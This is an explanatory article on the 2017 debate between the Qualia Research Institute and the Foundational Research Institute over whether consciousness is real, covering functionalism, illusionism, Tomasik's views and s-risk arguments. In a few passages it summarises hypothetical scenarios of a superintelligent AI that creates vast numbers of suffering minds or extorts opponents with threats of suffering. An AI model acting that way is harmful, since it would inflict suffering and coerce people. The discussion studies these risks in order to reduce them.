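# The 2017 dispute between the Qualia Research Institute and the Foundational Research Institute over whether consciousness is real

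## Who disagreed in 2017, and about what?

In July 2017 Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) published *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, a long critique of a small Berlin group that studied how to prevent large-scale suffering in the far future. Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), held that there is no objective fact about what suffering is or which beings suffer. Johnson argued that a group with this view of consciousness could not succeed in preventing suffering. Tomasik, some of his FRI colleagues and some outside readers replied in the comments.

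Both groups belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The dispute was friendly. Johnson praised FRI for taking suffering seriously and for not being afraid to look weird, and he called Tomasik thoughtful, generous in debate and "unfailingly principled".

### The two organisations

FRI began in July 2013, according to the EA Forum entry *Center on Long-Term Risk*. Tomasik, one of the founders, had worked as a data scientist and has written more than a hundred essays on reducing suffering. Max Daniel, who was executive director by 2017, explained the group's purpose that year at a conference in Boston. The text of his talk, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far.

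Daniel opened with an example from a television drama in which an operator wants an uploaded human mind, Greta, to work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up her time so that she sits through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. This would be an s-risk if it happened to a vast number of minds like Greta, but not if it happened to her alone. Daniel also argued that such an outcome could happen without anyone intending it. The first artificial minds might have no way to communicate, and their makers could cause them to suffer without noticing. A group with these worries will eventually have to say which machines can suffer, and Johnson's critique applies to that question.

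QRI was the project of Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who had studied computational psychology at Stanford. They wanted to describe experience mathematically, and in particular to explain what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant.

The name "Qualia Research Institute" was in use before the legal entity existed. Johnson was signing posts with it by December 2016, and he signed the critique the same way. Qualia Research Institute's *PrincipiaQualia*, an article in the group's wiki, puts the founding two years after Johnson's 2016 book, so in 2018. According to the timeline in Zuckerman (2021), *History & 2021 Strategy*, Gómez Emilsson and Johnson wrote on their own blogs until 2018, Romeo Stevens joined them in 2017, and the three incorporated QRI as a nonprofit in December 2018. Johnson (2021), in *Introducing Andrew Zuckerman, QRI's New Executive Director*, remembered the early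 QRI as "a small informal research collective". Zuckerman's timeline has the two men writing "independently" in those years, but in the critique Johnson calls Gómez Emilsson his colleague and writes "we" of QRI. "Independently" probably means only that each had his own blog. In July 2017, QRI was an unincorporated group of two or three people.

Both organisations have changed since 2017. FRI moved to London and on 6 March 2020 became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said the old name was confusing and grandiose for such a small group, and that Britain protects the term "institute". The staff left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, according to its *About us* page. Its main ethical aim is still to reduce involuntary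 suffering, including that of possible artificial minds.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reported that Jesse Clifton had stepped down as executive director in January 2025 and that Tristan Cook now led the group as managing director. The group's *Team* page still lists Tomasik as an adviser and Daniel as a trustee. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two streams of research, neither of which is about what consciousness is. One concerns the characters, sometimes malicious, that language models take on in training. The other concerns "safe Pareto improvements", ways for AI systems to bargain that should leave no party worse off.

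QRI still works on its original subject, but Johnson, who wrote the critique, had left by June 2023, when he published a shorter version of his book. QRI notes in its wiki that most of his later work remains compatible with its own. The group is still small, with two full-time members and a network of collaborators, according to its *A Review of 2024 and Plans for 2025*. In *QRI Research Revealed* (2025), an appeal built around a talk by Gómez Emilsson and a colleague, QRI asked for $1.5 million for its 2026 programme, the same sum Zuckerman had sought in January 2021. Much of the work now concerns psychedelic and meditative states, and QRI promised peer-reviewed papers and technologies to ease pain. It was still active in autumn 2026, when Qualia Computing invited readers to a gathering in Denmark in *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd* (2026).

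### The vocabulary of the dispute

*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience. When someone stubs a toe, nerves fire, the leg jerks back and the person may swear. The way the toe hurts is a quale.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem of consciousness" to the question of why there is any feeling at all. A dentist can explain how a drill excites the nerve in a tooth, how the signal reaches the brain and why the patient flinches. Someone troubled by the hard problem accepts this explanation but still asks why the drilling hurts.

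Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects on other mental states, and the behaviour it leads to. People also define alarm clocks by what they do. One may run on a spring, another on a quartz crystal, and a third as a program on a phone, but each is an alarm clock because it keeps time and rings at the hour its owner chose. If pain is like that, a silicon brain could have it as surely as a brain of cells, provided the silicon performed the same functions.

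*Type-A materialism* is Chalmers's label for a more specific position, that nothing about consciousness is left to explain once someone has explained the functions. (Tomasik says "type-A physicalism".) An engineer who has accounted for the position and speed of every car in a traffic jam doesn't need to explain the jam separately. Type-A materialists see the dentist's patient in the same way. They think that explaining the signal, the flinch, the complaint and the patient's firm conviction that it hurt explains everything about the pain.

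The most important terms here are realism and anti-realism about consciousness. Suppose two cooks argue over whether a crab feels anything when it goes into boiling water. A realist thinks there is a fact about this, independent of anyone's definitions, so one of the cooks is wrong even if nobody ever finds out which. An anti-realist thinks that once the cooks agree on everything that happens in the crab's nervous system, no factual question remains. They can still disagree about whether to call the crab conscious, but only as people might disagree about whether to call the same body of water a large pond or a small lake.

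An anti-realist of this kind can still say that they are in pain. Tomasik wrote, in a passage that Johnson quoted, "I know that I'm conscious," but he rejected the idea that consciousness is a further fact over and above the brain's workings. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) warns in its wiki that the terms confuse people because sceptics more often redefine consciousness than deny it. QRI holds a strong version of realism, in which consciousness is a fundamental feature of the universe that obeys mathematical laws, as gravity does. It also holds that the laws of physics fully describe what causes what, and that consciousness is another aspect of the same physical processes rather than a soul that pushes matter around. Both sides therefore agreed that brains obey physics.

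Johnson moved quickly between functionalism, type-A materialism and anti-realism, but some functionalists would object. A functionalist could hold that pain is one exactly specifiable function, so there is a fact of the matter about whether a crab has it. Tomasik's version, which Johnson called analytic functionalism, was looser. He looked for processes that *roughly* capture what people mean by words like "happy", and he thought different people could reasonably draw the boundary in different places.

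### Two kinds of anti-realism

Participants also discussed moral anti-realism in the comments, and often shifted between it and anti-realism about consciousness. Moral anti-realists deny that there are facts about right and wrong independent of what people value. Whether there are facts about who feels what is a separate question. One of the cooks could believe that the crab's pain is real, but that "boiling crabs is wrong" expresses an attitude rather than a fact. The other could believe that causing suffering is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, while doubting that there is a precise line between crustaceans that suffer and those that don't.

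In the thread, the commenter Wei Dai guessed that anti-realism about consciousness explained much of Tomasik's near-certainty about his values. Tomasik answered that his confidence came from anti-realism about morality, and that he would still put suffering first even if qualia were "real". Another reader summed up the position under attack as functionalism plus moral anti-realism, two respectable views, and did not mention anti-realism about consciousness.

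The mixing is understandable, because for people who think suffering is what makes the world bad, what counts as suffering is partly an ethical question. If they make the answer partly a matter of choice, they make part of their ethics a matter of choice too. Still, much of Johnson's case would also apply to a moral realist who shared Tomasik's view of consciousness, and an argument for moral realism would not show that a crab's pain is a further fact.

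### From a book to a comment thread

The public argument grew out of *Principia Qualia*, a short book that Johnson posted on his blog in November 2016. In it he proposed, among other things, that the pleasantness of an experience corresponds to the symmetry of a mathematical object that represents it. By December he was urging effective altruists to treat the definition of suffering as a research problem. He already saw FRI as an example of a group that seemed to assume the problem was too hard to be worth trying.

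In 2017 Johnson and Tomasik debated consciousness in the movement's Facebook group. Johnson asked what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, and Tomasik compared this to asking the same question about definitions of justice. Johnson drew on that debate and on Daniel's Boston talk for the critique.

Johnson alone wrote the critique, dated 20 July 2017, and presented it as his own considered evaluation. Gómez Emilsson reviewed a draft, as did Tomasik and Daniel, so the people it criticized saw the argument before publication. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it drew 76 comments, and on Gómez Emilsson's blog.

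QRI's site now carries the same text under a new title, *Against Functionalism* (2017), with Johnson's old title as the subtitle. The page is still dated July 2017, but its bibliography credits one of Tomasik's essays to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a name first used in March 2020, so this version, or at least its references, must date from then or later. The new title also shifts the target from one organisation to a doctrine that many philosophers hold.

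Johnson wrote that much of his critique of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) would apply equally to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two groups concerned with AI risk, and to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He gave three reasons for singling out FRI: Tomasik's essays had been hugely influential among effective altruists and were clear enough to criticise, FRI was unusually explicit that its concern was suffering, and work on s-risks was young enough for objections to make a difference. When a reader asked where the two AI groups had said anything about consciousness, Johnson replied that he was going by online writing, private conversations and the research they chose to do. That is thin evidence for an organisation's philosophy, and he conceded that the groups' views were harder to pin down than Tomasik's.

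The critique contains eight objections:

1. **Motte-and-bailey** (defending a bold claim by retreating to a modest one): FRI treats suffering as too vague to define objectively, yet definite enough to discuss and care about.
2. **Intuition duels:** people who agree that no fact settles what suffers have no way to resolve a disagreement about a particular animal or machine.
3. **Convergence requires common truth:** Tomasik hopes that views about suffering will converge, and they need something objective to converge on.
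4. **Reification** (mistaking an abstraction for a thing): the assumption that consciousness is only an abstraction has produced more confusion about moral value, not less.
5. **The hard problem is a red herring:** Tomasik should test his view against the idea that mathematics can represent every experience exactly.
6. **Mapping to reality:** nobody can objectively derive which computations a physical system performs, so nobody can derive whether it computes suffering.
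7. **Not fully biting the bullet:** if suffering is a kind of computation, FRI must accept some very strange consequences about copied, encrypted and reversed simulations of brains.
8. **A dangerous combination:** suffering is what is bad, eliminating it is critically important, and each person must define it for themselves; together these could justify anything.

Johnson considered the sixth objection fatal, and he suspected that most of his disagreement with FRI came down to it.

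## What did Tomasik mean by saying consciousness is "up to us to define"?

The phrase comes from *Is There a Hard Problem of Consciousness?*, an essay on Tomasik's site Reducing Suffering, and Johnson quoted it near the start of his critique. Tomasik meant that people choose which facts about a nervous system to call "consciousness". He thought this choice has no effect on the facts themselves, such as what happens in a dog's nervous system when it is hurt.

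In another essay on the same site, *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, Tomasik explained the comparison with justice that he also drew in his Facebook debate with Johnson. Once someone has settled on a definition of justice, how much of it a society has is a factual question. He treated insect suffering the same way. One person might call something suffering only if a brain keeps track of its own painful signals, and whether insect brains do this is an open scientific question. Another might ask only whether the animal avoids damage and learns from it, and would look for different evidence. In Tomasik's view, neither person is mistaken about the insect.

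Tomasik thought we have some choice in how we define consciousness, but not unlimited choice. *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (Tomasik, 2014) includes a dialogue between his intuition and his reductionism, in which one voice raises the "frequently criticized claim" that consciousness is whatever we define it to be. The reply is an analogy with politics. People can disagree about how much weight to give voting or free speech, and so about where free democracy begins, but Iceland is still more of a free democracy than Stalin's Russia was. The dialogue arrives at a mixture of "anything we pick" and "there is a definite answer". This position is much milder than the slogan "up to us to define", and Tomasik wrote it more than two years before Johnson's critique.

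### Life and élan vital

Vitalists once believed that living things contain a special force, the élan vital, which dead matter lacks. Biologists went on to explain growth, metabolism and reproduction without it. They also found no sharp boundary between living and nonliving things. A virus has genes and evolves by natural selection, but it has no cells and no metabolism of its own. Someone who knows all this and still asks whether a virus is *really* alive is asking how to define the word "alive". Tomasik thought the cooks' question about the crab was the same kind of question.

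In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), Tomasik described three ways to treat élan vital. A reductionist keeps the term and says it means the properties that define life. An eliminativist drops it as too imprecise. A "pan-vitalist" says that everything has a trace of it, since even atoms respond to stimuli and move toward equilibrium. All three could agree on the facts about every cell and crystal. Tomasik had variously called himself a reductionist, an eliminativist and a panpsychist (someone who thinks mind is everywhere) about consciousness. This confused his readers, so he explained that the three views differ only in words and imagery.

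Chalmers, an opponent, agrees with Tomasik that the difference between eliminativism and analytic functionalism is terminological. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, he counts both as type-A materialism. The example of a philosophers' zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience, helps explain why. Analytic functionalists find the idea incoherent, because the copy performs all the functions and they mean nothing more by "consciousness". Eliminativists use the word for the extra quality that philosophers have in mind, and they think nobody has it, so we are all zombies. Although these answers sound like opposites, both groups agree about what goes on in every head.

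The label "panpsychism" fits Tomasik's view less well, because many panpsychists treat experience as an ingredient of matter that physics leaves out, and he rejected any such ingredient. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he called his own version of panpsychism a kind of poetry. He defined a computation as any lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions, which makes every physical process a computation. He then proposed thinking of each kind of computation as its own kind of consciousness.

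Even if reductionism and eliminativism differ only in wording, Tomasik cared which one people used because he had found that many self-described reductionists kept slipping back into treating consciousness as an extra property. He thought eliminativism was harder to misunderstand, and compared it to training wheels. By 2015 he leaned toward giving up the word "consciousness." Early in the eliminativist essay, he insists that he does not deny that consciousness exists, but later he writes, "Consciousness doesn't exist." Both statements can be true only if the word changes meaning between them, from the everyday sense to the philosophers' one.

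### The argument from belief

Until 2009, Tomasik thought there was a gap between brain processes and experience. He changed his mind after many long conversations with his friend Carl Shulman. He thought the easiest way to reach the new view was to ask why people believe they are conscious.

He began with a picture that he attributed to most scientifically minded people. Signals enter the brain unconsciously, the brain combines them, and at some stage the processing becomes conscious. Tomasik marked that stage with a yellow star in a diagram. The person then comes to believe that they have qualia, and tells other people so. His argument against the star runs as follows:

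1. The belief is a physical state of the brain, with physical causes. Someone who remarks on an intense purple moves their lips because neurons fired, and those neurons fired because others had. Chalmers, who thinks qualia are real, accepts that a full explanation of the remark need never mention experience.
2. The same neurons would therefore produce the same belief with or without the star. A zombie would insist on its qualia just as sincerely as anyone else.
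3. So the belief is no evidence for the star, because people would hold it either way.
4. The star also has a price. It needs laws of its own to tie experiences to brain states, and somebody has to explain why the ties are so apt. When a brain believes in a gap between matter and experience, why does the person have the experience of believing this, and not the experience of sitting on a beach?
5. Occam's razor, the advice to assume no more than one needs, therefore favours the same diagram without the star.

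Tomasik also sketched how a brain might come to such a belief. In his example, the visual cortex sends short text messages to the rest of the brain. One message reports a dog in a park, with many colours, and adds that the image appears unified and that the whole of it is visible at once. The speech centre then produces the statement that the visual field is unified, even though no part of the brain has put a unified picture together. Tomasik admitted that real brains probably work quite differently, but he wanted a case in which one could trace every step to the belief without mentioning qualia.

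The argument works best against people who think that experience is something extra and has no effect on matter. Many physicalists reject both claims. They hold that pain is certain brain activity, as lightning is an electrical discharge. On this view, pain does cause the belief in pain, and there is nothing extra to remove. Chalmers calls these physicalists type-B materialists. Tomasik replied that they need to explain the identity. Someone who understands how water molecules behave can work out that water will be clear and liquid, but type-B materialists think nobody could work out from brain activity alone that someone is in pain. This looked to Tomasik like a form of dualism, with two properties and an unexplained link between them. On 22 July 2017, two days after the date on Johnson's critique, he added a note to the hard-problem essay conceding that he had wrongly treated these philosophers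 as one group, and that some of them do explain why there seems to be a gap.

Tomasik also responded to views closer to QRI's, which hold that experience is the inner nature of physical things. He argued that if this inner nature affects how matter behaves, a complete physics already covers it, and if it has no effect, it cannot explain why anyone talks about it.

Jonathan Erhardt, who discussed this with Tomasik, thought Tomasik relied too much on simplicity, since the simplest theory is that nothing exists and we are mistaken to think otherwise. Tomasik answered that someone who denied physics would have to treat almost every observation as a separate mistake, such as that chairs feel solid and that they fall when thrown. His own view required only one mistake, the belief that experience is something over and above what brains do.

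Erhardt's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that being able to conceive of one thing without another is usually a good guide to what exists. We can imagine every fact about the Earth staying the same while the moon is missing, which is why nobody tries to explain the moon by describing the Earth. Tomasik called this a good point, but replied that the moon at least has a sensible explanation, and that it isn't clear there are any facts about consciousness beyond the physical ones. A realist would say that whether such facts exist is the question in dispute.

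### Is anything more certain than experience?

Realists reply that the argument rests on premises about neurons and simplicity, and that a person in pain is surer of the pain than of any of those premises. *Consciousness and its discontents*, a post on the blog Nintil, illustrates this with an optical illusion in which two arrows look unequal. Once the arrows are measured, we give up our first impression because we trust the ruler more. The post argues that to give up the belief that we are conscious, we would need a premise stronger than "I am conscious", and that there isn't one. Vinding (2016), in *Consciousness Realism*, adds that all the beliefs we are aware of appear in consciousness, so anyone who reports not believing in consciousness is relying on it to make the report. Vinding is also a physicalist, so his realism doesn't involve a soul.

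Tomasik first answered that we can be certain of less than realists suppose. He agreed that something is going on when he feels pain. But he thought that whether it is an extra property or a set of brain functions is a theoretical question, which nobody can settle by paying closer attention to the pain. He could accept Vinding's statement that beliefs appear in consciousness, because it is true on either account.

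Tomasik also denied that an illusion needs someone to experience it. He argued that it needs only a false representation, so a system with no experience could represent itself as conscious without contradiction. "Your brain is like a cult leader, and you are its follower," he wrote, arguing that the brain also produces the feeling of certainty that one is conscious.

Tomasik used as one illustration the photograph of a dress whose colors people argued about online in February 2015. He saw white and gold, and couldn't see anything else until he covered the bright background and looked at one piece of the cloth. Within seconds the gold turned black. He took this as a lesson in how wrong we can be about what feels infallible. But the example does little for his case, because his mistake was about the color of the dress. Realists say we can't be wrong about how things look to us, and the dress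 did look white and gold to him.

The point that this certainty covers very little is much better, though it leaves room for a modest realism. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, defined consciousness by example. Sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams have it, the release of growth hormone does not, and consciousness is the most obvious thing that the first group shares and the second lacks. Tomasik thought this definition harmless as long as nobody gave the category a special place in nature, but he doubted the list of examples. He suggested that the part of the brain that controls hormones might be about as sentient as a snail, and people wonder whether snails are conscious. He also pointed out that people who believe in souls can sort things with souls from things without them quite consistently, but this doesn't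 require anyone else to believe in souls.

Nintil also mentions judging beliefs by how well they fit together. Eliminativism does well by that standard because it agrees with the rest of science and leaves nothing that doesn't fit. Tomasik reasoned this way, describing his opponents as relying on a single strong intuition while he had many weak arguments. This won't persuade someone who thinks that knowledge starts from what is most certain, and we can't use neuroscience to decide which standard to adopt. Tomasik also found the intuition hard to dismiss. He wrote of lying awake asking himself what subjective experience was, and when a friend wondered whether he had less of it than other people, he said that his was vivid.

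Tomasik credited these ideas to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that materialists should answer talk of qualia by asking "What qualia?" The position is now usually called illusionism. Frankish, in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, describes it as the view that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, is an illusion, so the task is to explain why it seems to exist. He considered calling it eliminativism but thought the word made the illusion sound like a simple theoretical error. Critics accuse illusionists of denying what they should explain. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, answers that this begs the question, since everyone agrees there is something we call conscious experience and the dispute is over what it involves. He admits that illusionists can so far offer only vague sketches of how a brain might produce the illusion, and Tomasik's text messages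 are one such sketch.

### The fish on the deck

Tomasik used the example of a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat to answer the worry that nothing is worth caring about if the world contains only physical processes. He described what happens inside the fish without asking whether it is conscious. People usually start with that question, and conclude that something terrible is happening if the answer is yes. In Tomasik's description, signals that something is wrong spread aggressively through the fish's brain. Its fear system switches on and releases stress hormones. The fish considers ways to escape, and its synapses change to form powerful memories. Tomasik wrote that he felt almost as much empathy when he read through this list as when he pictured the fish in agony in the ordinary way.

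Tomasik thought this approach could even be safer for animals. Someone who asks whether a creature is conscious may answer no and stop caring. A follower of Descartes, who believed animals were machines without feeling, could cut open a living dog and tell himself that its struggles meant nothing. An eliminativist can't dismiss the dog so easily, because a lot of aversive processing is plainly going on in its head, and this makes the vivisection at least somewhat bad.

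Tomasik's list is less purely physical than he presents it, though. It includes fear and the memory of "a terrible experience", which are everyday terms of the kind he was trying to do without. A list of only ion flows and synaptic weights might not evoke sympathy in most readers, so it is hard to tell whether Tomasik's own sympathy was a response to the physical processes or to the everyday words.

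Tomasik saw part of this problem himself. He warned that people who look at brains only as physical objects may come to value them for being intricate or beautiful, and wrote that we have to imagine ourselves in the victim's place to appreciate how awful torture is. He recommended alternating between the two perspectives. He also noted that he was describing his own reaction, as someone already committed to reducing suffering, and that the effect on other people is an empirical question.

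### Is an electron slightly conscious?

Unlike most people who share his view of qualia, Tomasik held that everything is conscious to some degree above zero. His reason concerned concepts in general.

Tomasik borrowed the idea of a "cluster in thingspace" from the website LessWrong. Each thing is a point in a space with one dimension for every feature a thing can have, such as its size or whether it can learn. A concept is a cloud of points, and the nearer a thing lies to the centre of the cloud, the better the concept fits it. A dining table lies near the centre of "table", and a rock that people use for a picnic lies further out. An atom is very far away, but it still has mass and can have other atoms stacked on it. Since no point is infinitely far from the centre, Tomasik concluded that everything fits every concept at least a little, and so everything is at least a little conscious.

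Tomasik didn't think that simple things have human-like minds. Once, while carrying flies out of his house in a plastic bag, he wondered whether this was how it feels to be a proton pump, the molecule that moves protons across a membrane. He decided it wasn't, because a pump has none of the machinery for seeing flies or making an effort. He also cared far more about insects than about plants or bacteria.

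Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, questioned Tomasik about this in October 2016 as part of a project on which beings deserve moral concern. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), both men were physicalists and functionalists who expected to find no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems. But Muehlhauser thought that a system needs certain features, working together in the right way, to be conscious at all. Similarly, the concept of furniture has fuzzy edges, but an electron isn't furniture even to a tiny degree.

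His other example was a person who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine. Nobody would tell this person to be a little fond of sea slugs because sea slugs are "at least a little bit" brutalist Ukrainian buildings. If Tomasik's reasoning works for consciousness, it works for every other concept too, so we learn nothing special about consciousness from it. Muehlhauser called the result "pan-everythingism about everything". Some of Tomasik's colleagues at FRI also doubted this part of his view.

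Tomasik agreed that people don't ordinarily talk this way, but he thought tiny degrees matter when someone is trying to maximise something and the numbers are huge. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide how much of a table an electron is, because there are about 10<sup>80</sup> electrons in the universe. The same goes for suffering. If one electron mattered a trillion-trillionth as much as a person, all of them together would matter as much as 10<sup>56</sup> people. Tomasik had no figure for an electron, but he thought the total might be morally relevant.

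His reply shows why the difference between zero and almost zero would matter, but it doesn't show that the figure is above zero. The distance from an electron to the centre of "consciousness" may well be finite, but whether the electron's fit is above zero depends on how one turns distance into fit. According to the notes, Tomasik used the inverse of the distance, roughly 1/*d*, which never reaches zero. One could equally use a measure that falls steadily to zero at some distance *r*, as Muehlhauser's view in effect does. Tomasik had allowed for this in *Dissolving Confusion*, where he wrote that anyone may draw a definite boundary if they don't mind its being arbitrary at the edge.

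In *Flavors of Computation*, Tomasik proposed setting a process's degree of consciousness by how strongly we feel moral concern for it. Muehlhauser felt no concern for electrons, so by that rule he was entitled to call their consciousness zero, and no fact about concepts could show that he was wrong.

None of this affects the argument about belief and qualia, which one can accept without accepting the claim about electrons, as Muehlhauser does. His 2017 report for Open Philanthropy describes his philosophical approach as naturalistic in the manner of Dennett.

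In practice the two men may not have disagreed much. If Tomasik's concern drops steeply enough as systems get simpler, the weight he gives an electron could be so small that he might as well treat it as zero. He told Muehlhauser that he disliked the thought of suffering in fundamental physics outweighing everything else, and that part of him wanted to care only about animals such as complex vertebrates. He dealt with this by giving several moral theories, including the one on which electrons count, a share of the vote, as if they were parties in a parliament.

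## Did FRI's work depend on Tomasik's view?

Johnson learned most of what he knew about FRI's philosophy of consciousness from Tomasik. His listed sources for the group's views include five of Tomasik's essays, four on Tomasik's personal site and one, *Flavors of Computation*, on FRI's. Johnson acknowledged that Tomasik seemed more focused on metaphysics than the other researchers, but he still wrote that "FRI believes in analytic functionalism" and that the group's metaphysics kept it from making progress. That would be true only if the staff shared Tomasik's view and their research depended on it. They could easily have shared the view without using it in their research.

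### What the staff believed

Kaj Sotala, an associate researcher at FRI, objected early in the thread. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* introduces him as someone who had published on consciousness. Sotala thought the critique looked sensible but doubted that "FRI's metaphysics" was the right name for its target, since he worked there and nobody had convinced him of the view. He was sceptical of the premise that suffering can't be defined objectively, and none of the three papers he had in review, submission or preparation, written with help from colleagues, relied on that premise.

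Sotala added that he hadn't properly read Tomasik's argument and might change his mind if he did. That makes his scepticism weaker evidence against Tomasik's view, but it strengthens his point about FRI, because if a researcher there could write three papers without studying the argument, the papers can't have depended on it much.

Lukas Gloor, another FRI researcher, said that qualia realists had worked at FRI part-time and as interns, and that some team members at the time had no strong opinion either way. He said that before 2016 the group had treated rough agreement on the importance of suffering as nearly necessary for hiring, but later relaxed even that. According to Gloor, Tomasik himself argued for a diversity of views more strongly than most people would.

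But Gloor also partly supported Johnson. His impression was that most FRI researchers considered functionalism and eliminativism the most likely views, though he added a question mark. He described Tomasik's position as eliminativism "plus a counterintuitive way to draw boundaries in concept space", and said his colleagues had more doubts about the boundaries, which make electrons slightly conscious. So Johnson was probably right about the staff's leanings, and the realists Gloor mentioned were mostly peripheral to the team.

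Not everyone who leaned toward functionalism liked it. Sotala called it at best a "least wrong" placeholder until somebody thought of something better, and said that everyone he knew of found it deeply unsatisfactory. Tomasik disagreed, saying that functionalism, perhaps with a few extra criteria of his own, perfectly captured how he preferred to think about consciousness. He was dissatisfied instead with how little anyone knew about the brain.

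Johnson replied to Sotala that FRI looked "very eliminativism-heavy from the outside", linking to the consciousness section of its research page, but accepted that it looked different from the inside. A commenter called kbog thought the outside view was fair, arguing that FRI had stated a position on consciousness in its published research, whereas people could only infer the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute from what their researchers happened to believe.

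Tomasik replied that readers should assume by default that an author doesn't speak for the whole organisation. He granted that publication is some evidence of an organisation's views, since a group is unlikely to publish a view it finds completely misguided. He also said that when FRI put his essays on consciousness on its site, it planned to add a counterpart for balance, but nobody wrote it. He thought the article would have defended type-F monism, Chalmers's name for the "inner nature" view of experience that Tomasik had argued against. That view is similar to Johnson's metaphysics.

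I would side with kbog on whether the criticism was fair.

FRI chose to host the essays, so a critic could reasonably respond to them as FRI's views. But hosting them didn't make the rest of FRI's research depend on them.

Another reader, whom Johnson addressed as Sören, objected to the choice of target. He thought the post belonged to a long-standing philosophical debate and should have been presented as an argument against an assumption, not against a group that worked under it. Otherwise, he thought, outsiders might conclude that FRI held a somewhat crazy position. He said researchers at the neuroscience institute where he worked made similar assumptions less explicitly and did productive work, including models of how animals evaluate good and bad outcomes. Johnson called the point reasonable and referred Sören to the reasons he had given for singling out FRI. QRI's later title for the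 critique, *Against Functionalism*, is much closer to what Sören wanted.

According to kbog, FRI was a fair target for criticism because it used money and people's time, and if its position was wrong, its work would be of little use and possibly harmful. Sören agreed, assuming the position was wrong. Neither asked whether FRI's work on s-risks depended on Tomasik's philosophy, which readers can check by reading that work.

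### The case for preventing s-risks

*Advisor at the Foundational Research Institute* (June 2016), a blog post by a newly recruited adviser, quotes FRI's description of itself. The fields listed include artificial intelligence, international relations and animal welfare, but not philosophy of mind. Because the list ends with "many other disciplines", the omission is weak evidence about whether FRI's work depended on Tomasik's view, and FRI's arguments are better evidence.

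That September, David Althaus and Gloor made the main case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). (The online text was last edited in August 2019, so some wording may be newer than the dispute.) They imagined a powerful AI that is indifferent to suffering and spreads through space. It might build worker robots, factories and simulations of the ancestral Earth, and it would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. In a conflict, it could extort a compassionate opponent by threatening to cause suffering. Althaus and Gloor pointed out that natural selection, which is also indifferent, has already produced vast misery among wild animals.

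None of this requires anti-realism. Someone who thinks there is a precise fact about which robots suffer can worry about robots just as much. The argument requires that some software could suffer, which functionalists find easy to accept and many realists could accept too.

Althaus and Gloor also argued that even if each scenario is unlikely, the chance that at least one happens may be fairly high. With ten independent scenarios that each have a 5% chance, it would be about 40%. But many of their scenarios assume that software can suffer, so they aren't independent. If there is a 50% chance that software can suffer, the combined chance of the scenarios that require it can't exceed 50%, however many there are. The nature of consciousness therefore matters a great deal to the size of the risk, but this doesn't favour Tomasik's answer.

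*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) went into more detail. The journal *Informatica* received the paper on 31 August 2017, six weeks after the date on Johnson's critique, so it may well be one of the three that Sotala mentioned. Its section on suffering caused by superintelligent AI reprints material that Gloor had published in 2016, so the paper wasn't simply a response to Johnson.

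In that section, Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may have evolved because it is the simplest way to guide behaviour. For the same reason, a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain. Even an AI whose goal was to maximise happiness could do this. They cite an estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might send out robots with suffering parts because designing better ones would take too long.

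They then call the requirements for consciousness and suffering "a major question mark". If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI is likely to create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires something more, such as a particular kind of self-model, it may create far fewer that suffer. They recommend research on the biological and algorithmic basis of suffering to find out how likely these outcomes are.

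This wording suggests that the question has an answer. Tomasik could reinterpret it as a question about how many algorithms meet a chosen definition of suffering. But on his view, the research could never show which definition to use, and the estimated risk would depend on that choice. So this part of the paper fits realism better than it fits Tomasik's view.

The same difficulty affects one of the paper's categories. A "net suffering outcome" is one in which people whose lives contain mostly suffering outnumber people whose lives are mostly happy. Applying this to a civilisation of software requires deciding which programs count as people and whether their lives are going badly, and an anti-realist has to make some of those decisions by choice. Other scenarios in the paper hardly raise the problem. For example, Sotala and Gloor worry that a cruel society could use advanced technology to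 keep criminals alive indefinitely and torture them, and nobody in the 2017 thread doubted that human beings can suffer.

The reasons Sotala and Gloor give for putting suffering first don't come from Tomasik's philosophy of mind either. One is that helping people who already exist matters more than creating new happy ones. Another is that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, for which they quote David Pearce, a philosopher whom Gloor described in the thread as highly confident of qualia realism. They also quote an essay by Gloor on the idea that happiness is the absence of suffering. He appeals to how contentment feels "from the inside", when nothing bothers us and we crave nothing more, which is an appeal a qualia realist could also make.

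FRI published work that depended on Tomasik's view, namely his own essays about it. FRI's two main arguments for preventing s-risks needed only the much weaker claim that some future minds, including some digital ones, could suffer. Johnson's critique could still apply to anyone at FRI who tried to say which minds could suffer.

### Was FRI too sure of its values?

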